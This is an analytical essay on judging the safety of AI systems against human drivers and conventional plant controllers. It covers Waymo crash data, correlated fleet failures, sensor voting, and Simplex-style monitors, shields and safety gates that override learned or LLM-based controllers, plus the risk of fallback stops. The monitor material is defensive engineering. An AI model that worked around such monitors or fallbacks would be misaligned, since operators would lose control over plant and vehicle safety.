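Very little of the difference comes from the cars being 10% safer at launch. If such cars drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent 1% of deaths, or about 370 a year at the 2016 level. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of miles would prevent 72%, or nearly 27,000 a year. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumption that an early launch brings these much safer cars sooner. Kalra and Groves argued that it would, because driverless cars learn from the miles they drive and test fleets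 were too small to drive many. If developers could reach the same standard with a small fleet, a strict policy would cause far fewer extra deaths.

These figures are forecasts, and events have followed neither scenario. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Instead, companies launched robotaxis in a few cities. By June 2026 the largest US operator, Alphabet's Waymo, was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. Yet Waymo's crash figures are already much closer to those of RAND's nearly perfect car than to those of its car with a 10% improvement, at least on the streets where Waymo operates. This suggests that improvement depends less on wide use than Kalra and Groves assumed, although Waymo did need to drive on public roads to improve.

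RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

### Waymo's crash record

The latest comparison comes from Waymo itself. The company counts every crash its cars had while driving without a human driver, whoever was at fault, over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026. It compares these with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

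| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

These intervals follow from Waymo's crash counts if the human rates are taken as exact. The first is the widest because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to show a difference.

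At these rates, suspending the fleet for four weeks would lead to about three more crashes with serious injuries if people drove the same 16 million miles instead. The increase would be smaller if some passengers took a train or stayed at home.

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, so the best check is a study by researchers outside the company.

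*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, compares crashes involving automated vehicles with those involving human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, while people often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 of 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from several companies. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

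Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with non-fatal injuries were 81% less frequent (68% to 89%). The reduction for all crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

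The estimated benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. One reason is that Waymo adds unreported injury crashes, which it estimates are 32% of the total. Another is that Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, whereas the IIHS study uses the whole urban area. Both of Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but both make its cars look better. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Even so, the rate of 0.67 that Waymo reports for its cars is 55% lower than the IIHS study's overall human rate of 1.49, so it is much harder to doubt that there is a benefit than to dispute its size.

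Teoh and colleagues list other differences between the two groups. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars cannot explain the whole result, because Waymo also counts injuries outside its cars and its airbag figures don't depend on passengers. The researchers also admit that deciding which incidents a person would report is subjective.

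*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing an AI system with what it replaces is valid only for the places and operating conditions that both share. Waymo's figures include little or no driving in snow and none on freeways. They also don't cover other companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that driverless cars from Cruise, then Waymo's rival in San Francisco, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell by particularly large amounts, but without mileage data it cannot show who crashes less.

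### Positive risk balance and the careful driver

A German government ethics commission argued in 2017 that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. Engineers call this requirement a positive risk balance. It compares the system with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone.

Some rules compare the car with a competent and careful human driver, which can be a much stricter standard than the average driver. Suppose drunk drivers account for 2% of miles and 30% of fatal crashes. Sober drivers then have a fatal crash rate 29% below the average. A car that is 10% safer than average would reduce total deaths if it replaced drivers at random, but a sober driver who switched to it would face a 26% higher risk of a fatal crash.

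UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane, shows how regulators can define a careful driver precisely. The system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in, the regulation's guidance uses a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 km/h, that driver travels about 19 metres before the brakes act. The system is not required to avoid a collision that the model driver could not have avoided.

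Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the two ideas by requiring the government to write safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim is a positive risk balance, although the Act doesn't use that term.

The right standard depends partly on whom the system replaces. In the comments on alyssavance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), one reader objects that drunk and tired drivers set too low a bar. Another replies that the average still matters, but it should cover only the drivers whom the cars replace. A robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober, but if the ride is cheap enough, it may also replace somebody driving home drunk.

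No crash statistics separate careful drivers from the rest, because nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive, but there are partial substitutes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones, which have modern driver aids. However, a new car may still have a careless driver, and Waymo took part in the study. Waymo also tests its software in simulation against a model driver who is sober and watching the hazard. Simulated results are weaker evidence than crashes on the road, but they test the careful-driver standard most directly.

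### A better average with a worse worst case

A driverless fleet can do less harm on average than human drivers and still be capable of a disaster they could never cause. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region. Suppose also that a driverless fleet would kill 20 a year in ordinary crashes, with a 1% chance each year that a faulty software update kills 2,000 people in a day. The fleet would kill an average of 20 + (1% × 2,000) = 40 people a year, so it easily has a positive risk balance. But the annual chance of the disaster is 50 times the limit Britain's safety regulator proposes for an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site.

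The crash record would probably not reveal the danger. There is a 90% chance that no such update occurs in ten years, and the record would then show 80% fewer deaths although the true reduction is 60%. alyssavance also fears that AI systems in general will appear safe, and almost always be safe, but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody foresaw.

Fleets are prone to failures that affect many cars at once because every car runs the same software. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a fatal crash in a year, the expected number of fatal crashes is one, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If 1,000 cars instead share a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that makes them all crash fatally that year, the expected number is still one, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 fatal crashes. Real fleets fall between these extremes. In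 a mild example of a shared fault, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 after minor collisions, according to a Reuters report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*.

Supporters of comparison can reply that shared software also lets a company correct every car once it finds a fault, which nobody can do with human drivers. The company can install each update on 1% of its cars first. If it finds the fault before updating the rest, the disaster in the example would kill about 20 people instead of 2,000. This is a good reply, but it relies on designing for the worst outcome, which a comparison of averages would not have led the company to do.

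Software updates also limit what a past record can prove. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. Before deploying a new release, it tests whether the release meets its acceptance criteria for safety, rather than treating the comparison as proof that the release is safe enough.

### Different victims

A lower death toll may also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. If driverless cars saved 100 drunk drivers and killed 20 cyclists who would otherwise have lived, total deaths would fall by 80. The cyclists could still fairly object that they were being put at risk for other people's safety, and the lower total would not be a sufficient reply.

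The best reply to the cyclist's objection is to check each group separately. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. If those figures are right, all three groups are safer and the objection is much weaker. The independent evidence is more limited. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate with cyclists 19% higher than for human drivers, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

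Some of the people injured by driverless cars would have been safe with human drivers. Defenders of comparison answer that nobody can identify these people beforehand, so each of them had reason to accept a policy that lowers everyone's risk. That answer works for a group only if the group's own risk falls, so a regulator who relies on it should require separate risk figures for cyclists and pedestrians as well as a total.

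### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

Many people want more than a small improvement. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. Some respondents judged levels of traffic risk for human-driven cars and others for self-driving cars, and the researchers compared the risks that equal shares of each group accepted. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the existing traffic risk.

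Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, which would satisfy the first demand but not the second. A supporter of comparison can argue that waiting to meet the second would lead to more deaths, whatever people say in surveys. But public opinion can also affect the number of deaths. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that ended whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Kalra herself told RAND that a backlash against even a fairly safe car might cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right time to launch is probably when the cars are somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. The comparison itself can therefore justify requiring more than a slight improvement before launch, if doing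 so prevents a longer delay later.

### The baseline in a plant and in a game

At a chemical plant, the AI system replaces an existing controller, and the comparison has to include the operators and the shutdown system that work with it. In the earlier reactor example, pressure exceeds its limit 0.1 times a year, operators miss one case in ten, and the shutdown function fails 2 times in 1,000. The expected number of deaths is

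0.1 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00002 a year.

If a learned controller lets the pressure climb once a year instead, the yearly risk of death rises to 0.0002. Suppose it also prevents one spoiled batch a year, worth $200,000. At the US value of $14.2 million per death, the added risk comes to about $2,600 a year. The new controller therefore does less harm overall if lost production counts as harm, but more if only deaths count. Anyone who proposes a comparison at a plant must say which harms count, and the safest course is to require that the new system be no worse in any injury class. Here the company could keep the better production and restore the old level of safety by making the shutdown function one-tenth as likely to fail.

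The plant may never have had a vessel burst, so its engineers have to estimate the risk under the present controls as well as under the AI system. The argument against delay is also weaker than it is on the roads, because a company that waits another year loses only some output, unless the present controls are injuring people.

When a Go program replaces a human opponent, expected harm is zero before and after. The comparison therefore gives no reason for caution or haste, and developers can choose the program based on how well it plays.

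## When to shut down a plant or hand it to a simpler controller

At a chemical plant, failing to shut down can kill people, while shutting down needlessly reduces production. Those two outcomes alone favour making the plant as ready to shut down as possible, which makes sense only if a needless shutdown costs nothing but money and operators tolerate frequent shutdowns.

### How a safety instrumented system works

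Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves separate from the equipment that runs the process. The ordinary controller, whether conventional or learned, adjusts feeds and temperatures continuously. The safety instrumented system acts only when a measurement crosses a preset limit, and it must then bring the plant to a safe state before harm occurs.

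*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline rated for 139 bar that feeds a section rated for 48 bar. Three transmitters measure the pressure. If at least two of them read 48 bar, a logic unit closes two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow alone. No mistake by a learned controller elsewhere in the plant could disable this shutdown function, as long as the two share no equipment.

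### How voting trades one error for the other

A pressure sensor can fail in two ways. It can stick at a normal reading and give no signal when the pressure is high, and nobody notices the fault until the next test. Or it can signal high pressure when there is none and cause a spurious trip. Suppose each sensor has 0.02 undetected dangerous failures and 0.1 spurious signals a year, technicians test it once a year, and a repair takes one day.

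When a single sensor fails dangerously, it stays failed for half a year on average before the test reveals the failure. The probability that the sensor doesn't work when needed is therefore 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. The sensor also trips the plant 0.1 times a year.

With two sensors, designers can shut the plant down when either gives a signal, so the shutdown fails only if both have stuck. The probability that both have stuck by time t is (0.02t)², which averages 0.02² / 3, or about 0.00013, over the year. (Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives a figure that is too low, because both sensors are most likely to have failed late in the year.) But either sensor can trip the plant by mistake, so spurious trips double to 0.2 a year.

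Designers can instead require both sensors to agree. One stuck sensor can then prevent a shutdown, and the failure probability rises to 0.02. A spurious trip now happens only if the second sensor gives a false signal during the one day it takes to repair the first. The two sensors together give 0.2 false signals a year, and the chance that the other sensor gives one within a day is 0.1 / 365, so the rate of spurious trips is about 0.00005 a year, or once in 18,000 years.

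The usual compromise is to fit three sensors and shut down when any two agree. Three pairs can fail, so the failure probability is 3 × 0.00013, or 0.0004. Spurious trips occur 0.3 × 2 × 0.1 / 365 = 0.00016 times a year. The *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a trade magazine for refiners, points out that this is no better than the either-of-two rule at preventing dangerous failures, or than the both-of-two rule at preventing spurious trips. Its advantage is that it does fairly well on both.

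These figures assume that sensors fail independently, which they often don't. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors on one connection to the pipe, which solids can plug. A technician can also miscalibrate both. Engineers write β for the share of a sensor's failures that disable all the sensors at once. If λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between tests, the either-of-two rule fails on demand with probability

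[(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2.

With β at 5%, the first term is 0.00012 and the second is 0.0005. The total is nearly five times the earlier figure, and four fifths of it comes from common causes. If 5% of spurious signals also share a cause, the full comparison is as follows.

| Shut down when | Fails on demand, β = 0 | Spurious trips a year, β = 0 | Fails on demand, β = 5% | Spurious trips a year, β = 5% |
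|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor signals | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Either of two signals | 0.00013 | 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.195 |
| Both of two signal | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.0195 | 0.005 |
| Two of three signal | 0.0004 | 0.00016 | 0.0009 | 0.005 |

Common causes of failure worsen the figures most where redundancy had improved them most. For the both-of-two rule, they raise the rate of spurious trips from once in 18,000 years to once in 200. The consultancy exida explains that they slightly improve the other two figures for a pair of sensors, because one shared event replaces two separate failures. The formulas in IEC 61508, set out in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), also include repair times and the failures that a sensor's own diagnostics detect.

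β is hard to estimate. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions and gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores look arbitrary. As β goes from 1% to 10%, the failure probability of the either-of-two rule rises from 0.0002 to 0.0011. Identical copies of a learned model make the same mistakes, so β for those mistakes is close to 100%.

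### What the choice of voting rule costs

The earlier reactor example allowed the shutdown function to fail 2 times in 1,000. A single sensor and the both-of-two rule miss that target, while the other two rules meet it and leave some allowance for failures in the logic and valves. A dangerous overpressure reaches the shutdown function 0.01 times a year and kills one person if the function fails. If each spurious trip costs $200,000, lost production comes to about $39,000 a year under the either-of-two rule and about $1,000 under the two-of-three rule. The either-of-two rule therefore costs $38,000 a year more and prevents one additional death in about 400,000 years, which is roughly $16 billion per death prevented. Expected cost clearly favours adding the third sensor.

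A designer planning for the worst case might still choose the either-of-two rule, but Ye warns that frequent spurious trips make operators distrust a safety function and bypass it. If they bypass the pair of sensors for four days a year, its failure probability rises by 4 / 365, or 0.011, which makes the pair slightly worse than a single sensor that nobody bypasses. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to state a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. According to Ye, many engineers overlook this requirement because they focus on the safety integrity level, and the standard gives no formula for the rate.

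Voting on sensors also doesn't prevent spurious trips caused by other equipment. In Ye's pipeline, either valve can stop the flow by closing when it shouldn't. If each did so once every 100 years, the two valves would cause 0.02 spurious trips a year, about four times as many as the sensors in the table.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

A plant can often avoid a shutdown by switching to a simpler, verified controller, as in the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this design, which is meant to let engineers benefit from complex software without proving it correct. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose flight software has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the older 747's control laws.

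The difficult part is deciding when to switch. If the monitor waits until pressure reaches its limit, the trusted controller may be unable to bring it down in time. The monitor must therefore ask whether the trusted controller could still keep the plant safe after the learned controller's next action. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) give a formal version for a system that moves in discrete steps:

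1. Engineers define the safe states, such as those with pressure below 10 bar.
2. They work out a smaller set, D, of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. At each step the learned controller proposes an action, a, in the current state, s.
4. The monitor works out F(s, a), the set of every state that could follow, including those that disturbances might cause.
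5. If all of these states are in D, the system carries out the action. If even one is outside D, the trusted controller acts instead.

If the system starts in D, it never leaves, because every approved action and every action of the trusted controller leads only to states in D. The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it holds however unreliable that controller is.

Suppose the monitor at the reactor checks once a minute and the pressure limit is 10 bar. After the trusted controller cuts the feed, pressure can rise by another 1.2 bar before cooling takes effect, so with the feed running, D contains pressures up to 8.8 bar. At 8.2 bar, the monitor allows an action that could add up to 0.5 bar in the next minute, because the pressure would reach 8.7 bar at most. At 8.5 bar, the same action could raise the pressure to 9.0 bar, which is outside D, so the trusted controller takes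 over even though the pressure is still 1.5 bar below the limit.

The proof fails if F is incomplete. If an impurity in the feed could make pressure rise by 0.8 bar a minute, the action approved at 8.2 bar could lead to 9.0 bar, and then to 10.2 bar before cooling took effect. Engineers could assume the faster rise from the start, but the monitor would then block that action at any pressure above 8.0 bar, and the plant would spend more time under the less efficient controller. They face a similar choice with sensors, because a system that acts more readily on sensor readings also intervenes needlessly more often.

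Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The US Air Force has used one version on F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up when it is almost too late to avoid hitting the ground. Its designers ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

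In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers call the monitor a shield. Jin and colleagues note that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their shield checks several steps ahead. If it predicts an unsafe action, it simulates the program and itself together to find a better safe route. They tested it only in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares on a small map. Computing D is much harder for a reactor, whose state includes temperatures, concentrations and the heat stored in its walls.

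### Learned controllers in working plants

Engineers can put a learned controller above the conventional ones instead of replacing them. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes designs in which the learned controller chooses targets for the process and a conventional controller tries to reach them within its limits. The conventional controller may be a PID controller, which adjusts a valve according to the present error, past errors and how fast the error is changing. Or it may use model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a mathematical model of the plant. If the learned controller fails, operators can set the targets themselves.

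*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (DeepMind and Google, 2018) describes a program that controls cooling in Google's data centres. If the program fails, conventional rules take over. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors and chooses the cooling settings that it predicts will use the least energy within safety limits. It discards actions about which it has low confidence, and the data centre's own control system checks each remaining instruction against limits set by the operators, who can leave AI control at any time. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) tested a related approach at two commercial facilities and reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

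Chemical plants have come closer to the reactor example. In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning program control a distillation column for 35 days. Operators had adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage them. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the program permanently in 2023 after a trial of almost a year. The companies reported 40% lower steam use than under manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such programs were controlling gas treatment at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili plant and had cut steam use by 10–15%.

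These results are good evidence that learned controllers can save energy in real plants, but much weaker evidence about fallbacks. Overheating in a data centre damages servers and interrupts services, and operators can return to ordinary control within minutes. The column trial was also short compared with the interval between dangerous events. If a dangerous overpressure occurs once in ten years, a year-long trial has a 90% chance of containing none.

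### Experiments in simulated plants

Developers can test dangerous events safely in simulation. Three recent experiments use different fallbacks, and all of them ran only on simulated plants.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) covers the decision whether to put a learned controller into use. The method tests the controller under simulated sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. It estimates the controller's probability of failure under the expected mix of conditions and adds a safety margin based on errors in earlier estimates. If the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, the method accepts the controller. If the estimate alone exceeds 5%, the method rejects it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the plant under conventional control. With a margin of 2 percentage points, for example, it would accept an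 estimate of 2%, abstain at 4% and reject at 6%.

In simulations of papermaking and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases. When real conditions differed from the expected mix by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%, but regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

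In the papermaking tests, "unsafe" means that the paper's weight or moisture went outside set limits. An unsafe rate of 4.4% may be tolerable when the result is spoiled paper, but not when a vessel could burst. The conventional controllers had higher unsafe rates, 22.3% for PID control and 11.2% for a cautious form of MPC. Jang and colleagues use that form of MPC, with limits 15% tighter, as their fallback. Handing over to a conventional controller therefore doesn't guarantee safety unless somebody has verified that controller for the conditions in which it takes over.

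In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a large language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, while conventional controllers moved the valves. When the column started away from its normal conditions, the model reached the target with about a third of the error of a conventional MPC system. When the feed changed during steady operation, its error was ten times larger. In some runs the model treated the disturbed state of the column as a new target and followed it away from the specification.

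Rosenthal then added a safety gate. For each proposal, the gate copies the state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and checks nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If the copy breaks a limit, the gate blocks the proposal and substitutes the last target it accepted. In the worst-affected conditions, this cut the error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.8. But no run that Rosenthal examined returned to its specification within the hour. The first small steps away from the target each passed the check, so the last accepted target was already wrong. A Simplex system avoids this problem because it falls back to a controller that can keep the plant safe instead of the untrusted program's previous choice.

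The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. It made 534 of those blocks because the specified purity of 0.99 was also the upper safety limit, so ordinary control errors of less than 0.001 counted as violations. In 221 cases the gate blocked the specification and replaced it with the same specification. In 51 others it blocked the first proposal of a run, and the run ended because there was no earlier target to use. The other 318 blocks corrected proposals that had strayed from the specification. Rosenthal's main remedy is to set the target slightly inside the limit, which would prevent most of the needless interventions. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions also stopped it from following the disturbed column, which it had done in 6 of 10 runs.

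In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) adjust a learned controller's actions instead of replacing them. They trained two controllers and a model that predicts the cost of each action, using records from a simulated polymer reactor. This cost model is convex, so for any reactor state its predictions form a single bowl with no false low points. At each step, the system moves the proposed action a little way down the bowl. The convex model predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary neural network, but its corrections worked better.

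The correction raised a weak controller's average score from 39.5 to 71.3, on a scale where 0 is the worst run in the training records and 100 is the best. A strong controller's average barely changed, from 92.0 to 92.3. During reactor startup, the strong controller's average fell from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1. A designer who wants the best average result would leave that controller alone during startup, while one who designs for the worst outcome would correct it. Neither choice is guaranteed to work, because the cost model is learned and could be wrong in conditions the records don't cover. Durkin and colleagues, some of whom work for Shell, say industrial use of reinforcement learning remains rare.

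### When a shutdown endangers people

A needless shutdown can endanger people as well as cost money, because every shutdown leads to a restart, and restarts are dangerous. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, warns that process safety incidents occur five times as often during startup as during normal operation. In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting a unit after maintenance, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180. That restart followed a planned stop, but a spurious trip also forces operators to restart equipment, often at short notice.

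Even a small restart risk can change which voting rule is safest. Suppose each restart has probability q of killing someone. Using the figures without common causes, the expected deaths a year are

either of two: 0.01 × 0.00013 + 0.2q

two of three: 0.01 × 0.0004 + 0.00016q.

The two-of-three rule is safer once q exceeds about one in 75,000, or about one in 79,000 with β at 5%. If restarts are more dangerous than that, a designer who cares only about deaths should choose the two-of-three rule, which shuts the plant down less readily.

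The stopped state can also be dangerous. In 2015 ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had put a cracking unit into a standby mode when hydrocarbons flowed back into equipment that was still energised and exploded. The explosion injured four workers and threw a large piece of debris close to a tank of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. Nuclear reactors need cooling for a long time after they stop, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems and the fuel in three reactors melted. A program controlling such cooling could not treat switching itself off as a safe fallback.

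Other shutdowns harm the people who depend on a plant's output. The blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada spread after a protective relay in Ohio disconnected a power line whose heavy load registered as a short circuit. More than 500 generating units then shut down, many to avoid damage. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimate that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

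Suppose a needless emergency shutdown at a power station has a one-in-100 chance of causing a blackout that kills 90 people. (Most shutdowns are far less dangerous, because grids keep spare capacity.) At the US value of $14.2 million per death, the expected cost of the blackout is $12.8 million, and lost output adds $200,000. If the failure that a shutdown is meant to prevent would cost $1 billion, the station should shut down when the chance of that failure exceeds about one in 77. Counting only the lost output would put the threshold at one in 5,000. If one restart in 10,000 kills someone, that risk adds only $1,420 to the cost of a shutdown, which hardly changes the threshold.

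Medical oxygen can be even more urgent. In April 2021 a leak from a storage tank interrupted the supply at a hospital in Nashik, India, for about half an hour, and at least 22 patients died. A trip at an oxygen plant need not cause deaths, because hospitals normally hold a reserve. If the reserve lasts two days, the company loses production but no patient is harmed when the plant restarts within a day, whereas patients may die if the restart takes three. The severity of a shutdown therefore depends on its length and the amount of oxygen in reserve, so adding storage can make stopping safe again without changing the controller.

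## Whether stopping is safe for a driverless vehicle

A stationary driverless car will not run anyone over, but other vehicles can still hit it, and it can block an ambulance. The car can reduce these risks only through where it stops and how long it stays there, whereas a plant can make its shutdowns safer by storing more of what it produces.

### What a minimal risk condition is

SAE J3016, an engineering standard that defines the terms of automated driving, describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to that condition. The European Union's definition of the manoeuvre adds that the vehicle should stop "in a safe condition". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) avoids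 that phrase because a car in a minimal risk condition may still pose more risk than people accept. "Minimal" means only that the car had no better option. If its power supply fails in a tunnel with no shoulder, the minimal risk condition may be a stop in the lane, which isn't a safe state because a lorry could hit the car.

Braking in a straight line whenever something fails doesn't minimise risk, because it ignores the car's surroundings. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked straight ahead with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

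### Stopping in lane, on the shoulder or limping on

In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) ask what should happen once a private car has stopped. A remote operator can leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a better place using whichever of its systems still work, and the best choice depends on the road.

| Fallback | Motorway | City or rural road |
|---|---|---|
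| Stop in lane | Usually unsafe; the operator should try at once to resume the trip or reach the shoulder | Less dangerous, but the car should still move aside if it can |
| Stop on the shoulder | Usually the least dangerous place, though not always acceptable | Usually acceptable for long enough to arrange a recovery |
| Limp on | To the shoulder, the next exit or a parking area | Slowly to the roadside |

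The main difference between the two kinds of road is speed. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, stopping takes about 110 metres from 110 km/h but only 35 metres from 50 km/h. City drivers also meet stationary cars more often, so they are more likely to expect one.

Moving a stopped car has its own dangers. The operator's connection may drop halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane and stop there. Other drivers may already be steering around the car when it starts to move. Even a car with no fault may be safer staying on a motorway shoulder than rejoining fast traffic, for example if it stopped for heavy rain that has since passed.

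Kröger and Brettin based this ordering on reasoning, not crash data, and they warn that measured risks could change it. They also describe cases in which both staying and moving are unacceptable. They suggest settling this before the trip by allowing a car to drive only where it could reach an acceptable stopping place. A car that can't reach the end of a long tunnel after a fault would have to take another road, even though it can drive through the tunnel when nothing fails.

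### The threshold when stopping is dangerous

The basic threshold rule told the car to stop once p × L exceeded c, on the assumption that the stop itself harmed nobody. Let q be the chance that stopping causes harm and M the severity of that harm. The expected loss from stopping is then q × M + c, so the car should fall back only if

p × L > q × M + c.

Suppose driving on has a one-in-500,000 chance of killing someone. If a death is valued at $14.2 million, the expected loss is $28.40. If stopping costs $10 and is harmless, the car should stop. But if stopping has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone, its expected loss is $152, including the $10, and the car should drive on. Stopping is the better choice only if its chance of killing someone is below about one in 770,000. No company could measure such a small chance by watching its cars stop, because it would need millions of stops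 in similar conditions.

The place changes the threshold enormously. The chances in this table are illustrative.

| Where the car would stop | Chance that the stop kills someone | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Empty car park | 0 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| City street | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 590,000 |
| Motorway shoulder | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 93,000 |
| Motorway lane | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

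A car with one fixed threshold would stop too readily on a motorway or too rarely in a car park.

The same calculation can rank several fallbacks. If driving slowly to the shoulder has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone and waiting there adds one in 100,000, the total is about a ninth of the risk of stopping in the motorway lane, which is roughly one in 1,000. If the steering has failed and driving to the shoulder has a one-in-500 chance of killing someone, the car should stop in the lane.

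The chance q also depends on how long the car stays stopped. Suppose a car on a shoulder has a one-in-a-million chance per minute of being in a fatal collision. After ten minutes the total chance is one in 100,000, and after an hour it is about one in 17,000. A company can therefore make the same stop safer by sending help sooner.

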